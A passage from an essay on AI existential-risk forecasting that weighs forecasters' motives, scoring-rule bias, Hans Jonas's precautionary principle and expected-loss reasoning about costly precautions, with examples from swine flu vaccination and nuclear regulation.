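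Some people also have motives to play down the danger. AI companies would lose money if governments restricted their products, and *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that some opponents of California's AI safety bill were self-interested companies. People who have spent their careers building AI may not want to believe that it is dangerous. But companies can also gain from warnings, since a product that could destroy the world sounds powerful, and strict rules may hurt smaller competitors more.

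Both camps stand to gain research money. The Cosmos Institute reports that the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its donations, has directed hundreds of millions of dollars towards reducing existential risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as an ordinary technology, want more money for research that treats it as one. The AI Futures Project replies that such research is already much larger than research on existential risk. It says that Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people working on problems such as bias and privacy in 2024, and estimates that all companies together had about 125 working on catastrophic misalignment. That estimate relies on a projection from 2022. Both camps also compete for attention, and writers can attract readers by predicting doom or by mocking people who predict it.

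Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules add to the bias, because the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast that is far too low much more than one that is too high. They suggest that an unsure forecaster should choose a figure near the top of their range, although the average gives the best expected score, as they acknowledge in a note. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report 0.505%. This is the right answer for a person who can't tell which figure is true, but it is about 50 times the lower one, so it looks alarmist to anyone who believes the risk is 0.01%.

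Forecasters' motives are a reason to check their forecasts, but they don't show how large the errors are. Bright Line Watch's experts could have had many reasons to exaggerate threats to democracy, and Little needed the outcomes to measure how much they exaggerated.

### Jonas's principle and the cost of precautions

The philosopher Hans Jonas defended pessimism as a rule for acting in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when a technology could threaten humanity's survival, the bad prognosis should prevail over the good one. He did not claim that the bad prognosis was more likely to be true. He thought nobody could reliably predict the distant effects of modern technology, and that this was a reason for caution.

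Jonas gave several reasons for the rule. Evolution proceeds in small steps and can continue despite many mistakes, but technology takes large steps that people may be unable to reverse. Humanity can live without the greatest possible good but not with the greatest evil. People may gamble with their own interests, but they have no right to gamble with everyone else's existence. He allowed ordinary risks, and he thought a leader could justifiably risk everything to avert a catastrophe, but not merely to make a tolerable life better.

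The usual alternative is to compare expected losses. Suppose that a precaution costs C, the harm would cost L, and the precaution reduces the chance of the harm from p to q. It is worth taking if

(p − q) × L > C, or p − q > C/L.

If C is 1 and L is 100, the precaution is worth taking only if it removes more than one percentage point of risk. Suppose 98 out of 100 warnings are false. Someone who takes a fully effective precaution every time will look foolish 98 times but lose only 100 in total, while someone who ignores every warning will lose 200 in the two disasters.

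The result depends on how well the precaution works. If it prevents only half of the disasters, the cautious person loses 100 to precautions and 100 to the remaining disaster, which is no better than doing nothing. If it prevents a quarter, the expected total loss is 250, which is worse.

Expected loss already accounts for the size of the disaster, so people who use it have no reason to exaggerate the probability as well. If Ben exaggerates a 0.4% risk to 2%, he will pay 1 for a precaution that saves him only 0.4 on average.

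Jonas's principle can require a precaution that isn't justified by expected loss. Suppose a measure costs 1 and lowers the probability of a loss of 100 by half a percentage point. It reduces the expected loss by only 0.5, less than it costs. Jonas would still favour it if humanity's survival were at stake and the threat were credible. He doesn't need an exact probability, which is an advantage if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the numbers, but he does need some way to decide which threats are credible. In Lohn's terms, he comes close to acting on Plausibility. This is very demanding, because even the sceptic in Lohn's example, who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance, would have to call it about 50% plausible, since half of what matters is unknown to them.

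A more serious difficulty is that precautions can also be dangerous. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine appears to have caused a few hundred cases of a paralysing illness. A worldwide ban on advanced AI might delay cures for diseases, lead to a war over its enforcement or give a government the means to control everyone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle therefore forbid every option, including doing nothing. Jonas's principle has the same problem whenever both the technology and the precaution could end in catastrophe.

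Expected loss can account for this by adding a precaution's own danger to its cost. If the precaution in the earlier example also carried a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100, its total cost would be 2, and it would have to remove more than two percentage points of risk. The 100 warnings would then no longer justify it. By the same reasoning, measures that are reversible and use few resources need much less evidence. Watching the asteroid YR4 took only some telescope time, so a 2% chance of impact easily justified it.

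Expected loss is hard to use when L is enormous. If extinction means eight billion deaths, a precaution that kills a thousand people is worth taking if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in eight million. If L also includes everyone who might otherwise live in the future, almost any reduction is enough to justify the precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Nobody can tell whether a policy reduces the risk of extinction by one in eight million or increases it by the same amount, so the calculation can support opposite policies.

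Some people would solve this by ignoring very small probabilities, but whether they respond to a risk then depends on how they divide it up. If they ignore anything below one in a million, they will respond to a risk of one in 100,000, but will ignore the same risk when it is listed as 20 separate causes, each with a chance of one in two million.

The objection has little force against someone who thinks that extinction has a 3% chance, or even 0.38%, and that a particular policy would remove much of that risk. Engineers and regulators often act on smaller risks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses a benchmark of at most one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that engineers calculate the accident rate from detailed models of the reactor and records of how often its parts fail, and that nobody can yet do the same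 for AI.
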